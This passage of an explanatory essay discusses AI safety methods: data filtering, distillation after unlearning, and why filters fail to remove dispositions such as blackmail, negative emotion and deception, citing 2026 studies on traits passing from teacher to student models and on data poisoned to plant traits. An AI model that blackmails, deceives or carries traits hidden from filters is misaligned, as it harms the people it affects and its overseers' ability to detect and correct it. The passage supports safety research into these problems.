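Developers can avoid hidden realizers altogether if the model never learns the dangerous material, and the simplest way to do this is to filter it out of the pretraining data. A filtered model has no hidden capability to recover, so the kind of test that restored capabilities after unlearning should fail, and anyone who wants the capability has to teach it from new data. Developers still need to test for the capability, because the model may learn part of the subject from texts the filter missed or infer it from related subjects.

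How much useful knowledge a model loses through data filtering depends on how strictly developers filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares its method with two filters meant to keep a model from learning biology. The weak filter removes only articles classified as biology, which leaves the biology in articles about medicine. The strict filter also removes articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. Developers therefore have to either let some dangerous material through or accept a model that knows much less about useful subjects. Filtering also requires them to decide before pretraining, the most expensive stage, what the model should not know.

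Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, can make a removal permanent after the fact. If unlearning has merely blocked the teacher from outputting some knowledge, its answers contain little of that knowledge. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what those answers contain, so it would lack the hidden knowledge. The developers must pay to train a second model, which may be worse than the teacher at everything else, and the block must hold on every prompt they use to produce the student's training data.

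That reasoning works better for facts than for dispositions. A teacher that never states a fact gives its student little chance to learn it, but a disposition can show in a model's answers on any subject. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 study by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites work by Arthur Conmy in which students inherited negative emotion, political censorship and a readiness to blackmail from their teachers. Students could inherit such traits even after researchers removed the training documents that obviously displayed them.

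Researchers can find traces of this inheritance. Rosser and colleagues developed a method that identified a trait from data deliberately poisoned to pass it on, without needing a description of the trait in advance. A developer could run a similar check before training a student model, though a method that finds a planted trait may miss one that arose by accident.

### Dispositions that draw on general abilities

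Filtering is also less effective when developers apply it directly to dispositions. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly at preventing that trait. They studied a version of Google's Gemini whose later training consisted only of imitating example answers. The three traits they examined were expressing negative emotion, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

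They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but dropping the prompts did not. One possible explanation they give is that mild versions of a trait get past the filter and grow into stronger ones. Another is that training leads a model to infer what sort of assistant would give the answers it sees. If so, the harmless answers left after filtering still come from the same character, and the student learns that character. Answers from a different teacher would give the student evidence of a different character, which deleting prompts does not do.

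Developers can therefore act on a disposition without locating it in the network. They can change the teacher that writes the examples, or intervene while the disposition is forming, as with persona vectors during fine-tuning. But changing the teacher affected negative emotion less than the other two traits, and Engels and Nanda still do not know which features of the data transmit a behavior despite filtering.

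Routing a disposition to one region would be harder than routing virology. A classifier can recognize an article about viruses, but a model could learn to deceive from novels, histories of espionage, negotiation advice and poker commentary, and it needs much of the same material to recognize a scam or understand why someone might lie. Sending all of it to a region that developers later delete would resemble the strict filter but remove far more useful knowledge. Sending only blatant examples of an AI system deceiving its users would remove little useful knowledge, and might remove a deceptive persona if the model had learned one from those examples. It would not affect Soares's imagined AI, which could have learned to search graphs from route planning.

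Removed capabilities and removed dispositions also return under different conditions. A model that has truly lost its knowledge of virology needs texts about virology, or an equivalent source, to get it back. Deception can form again without any deceptive examples if the model has the general abilities it requires and deceptive answers earn more reward than honest ones. A developer who has removed deception must therefore keep checking what later training rewards and test the model again after each round.
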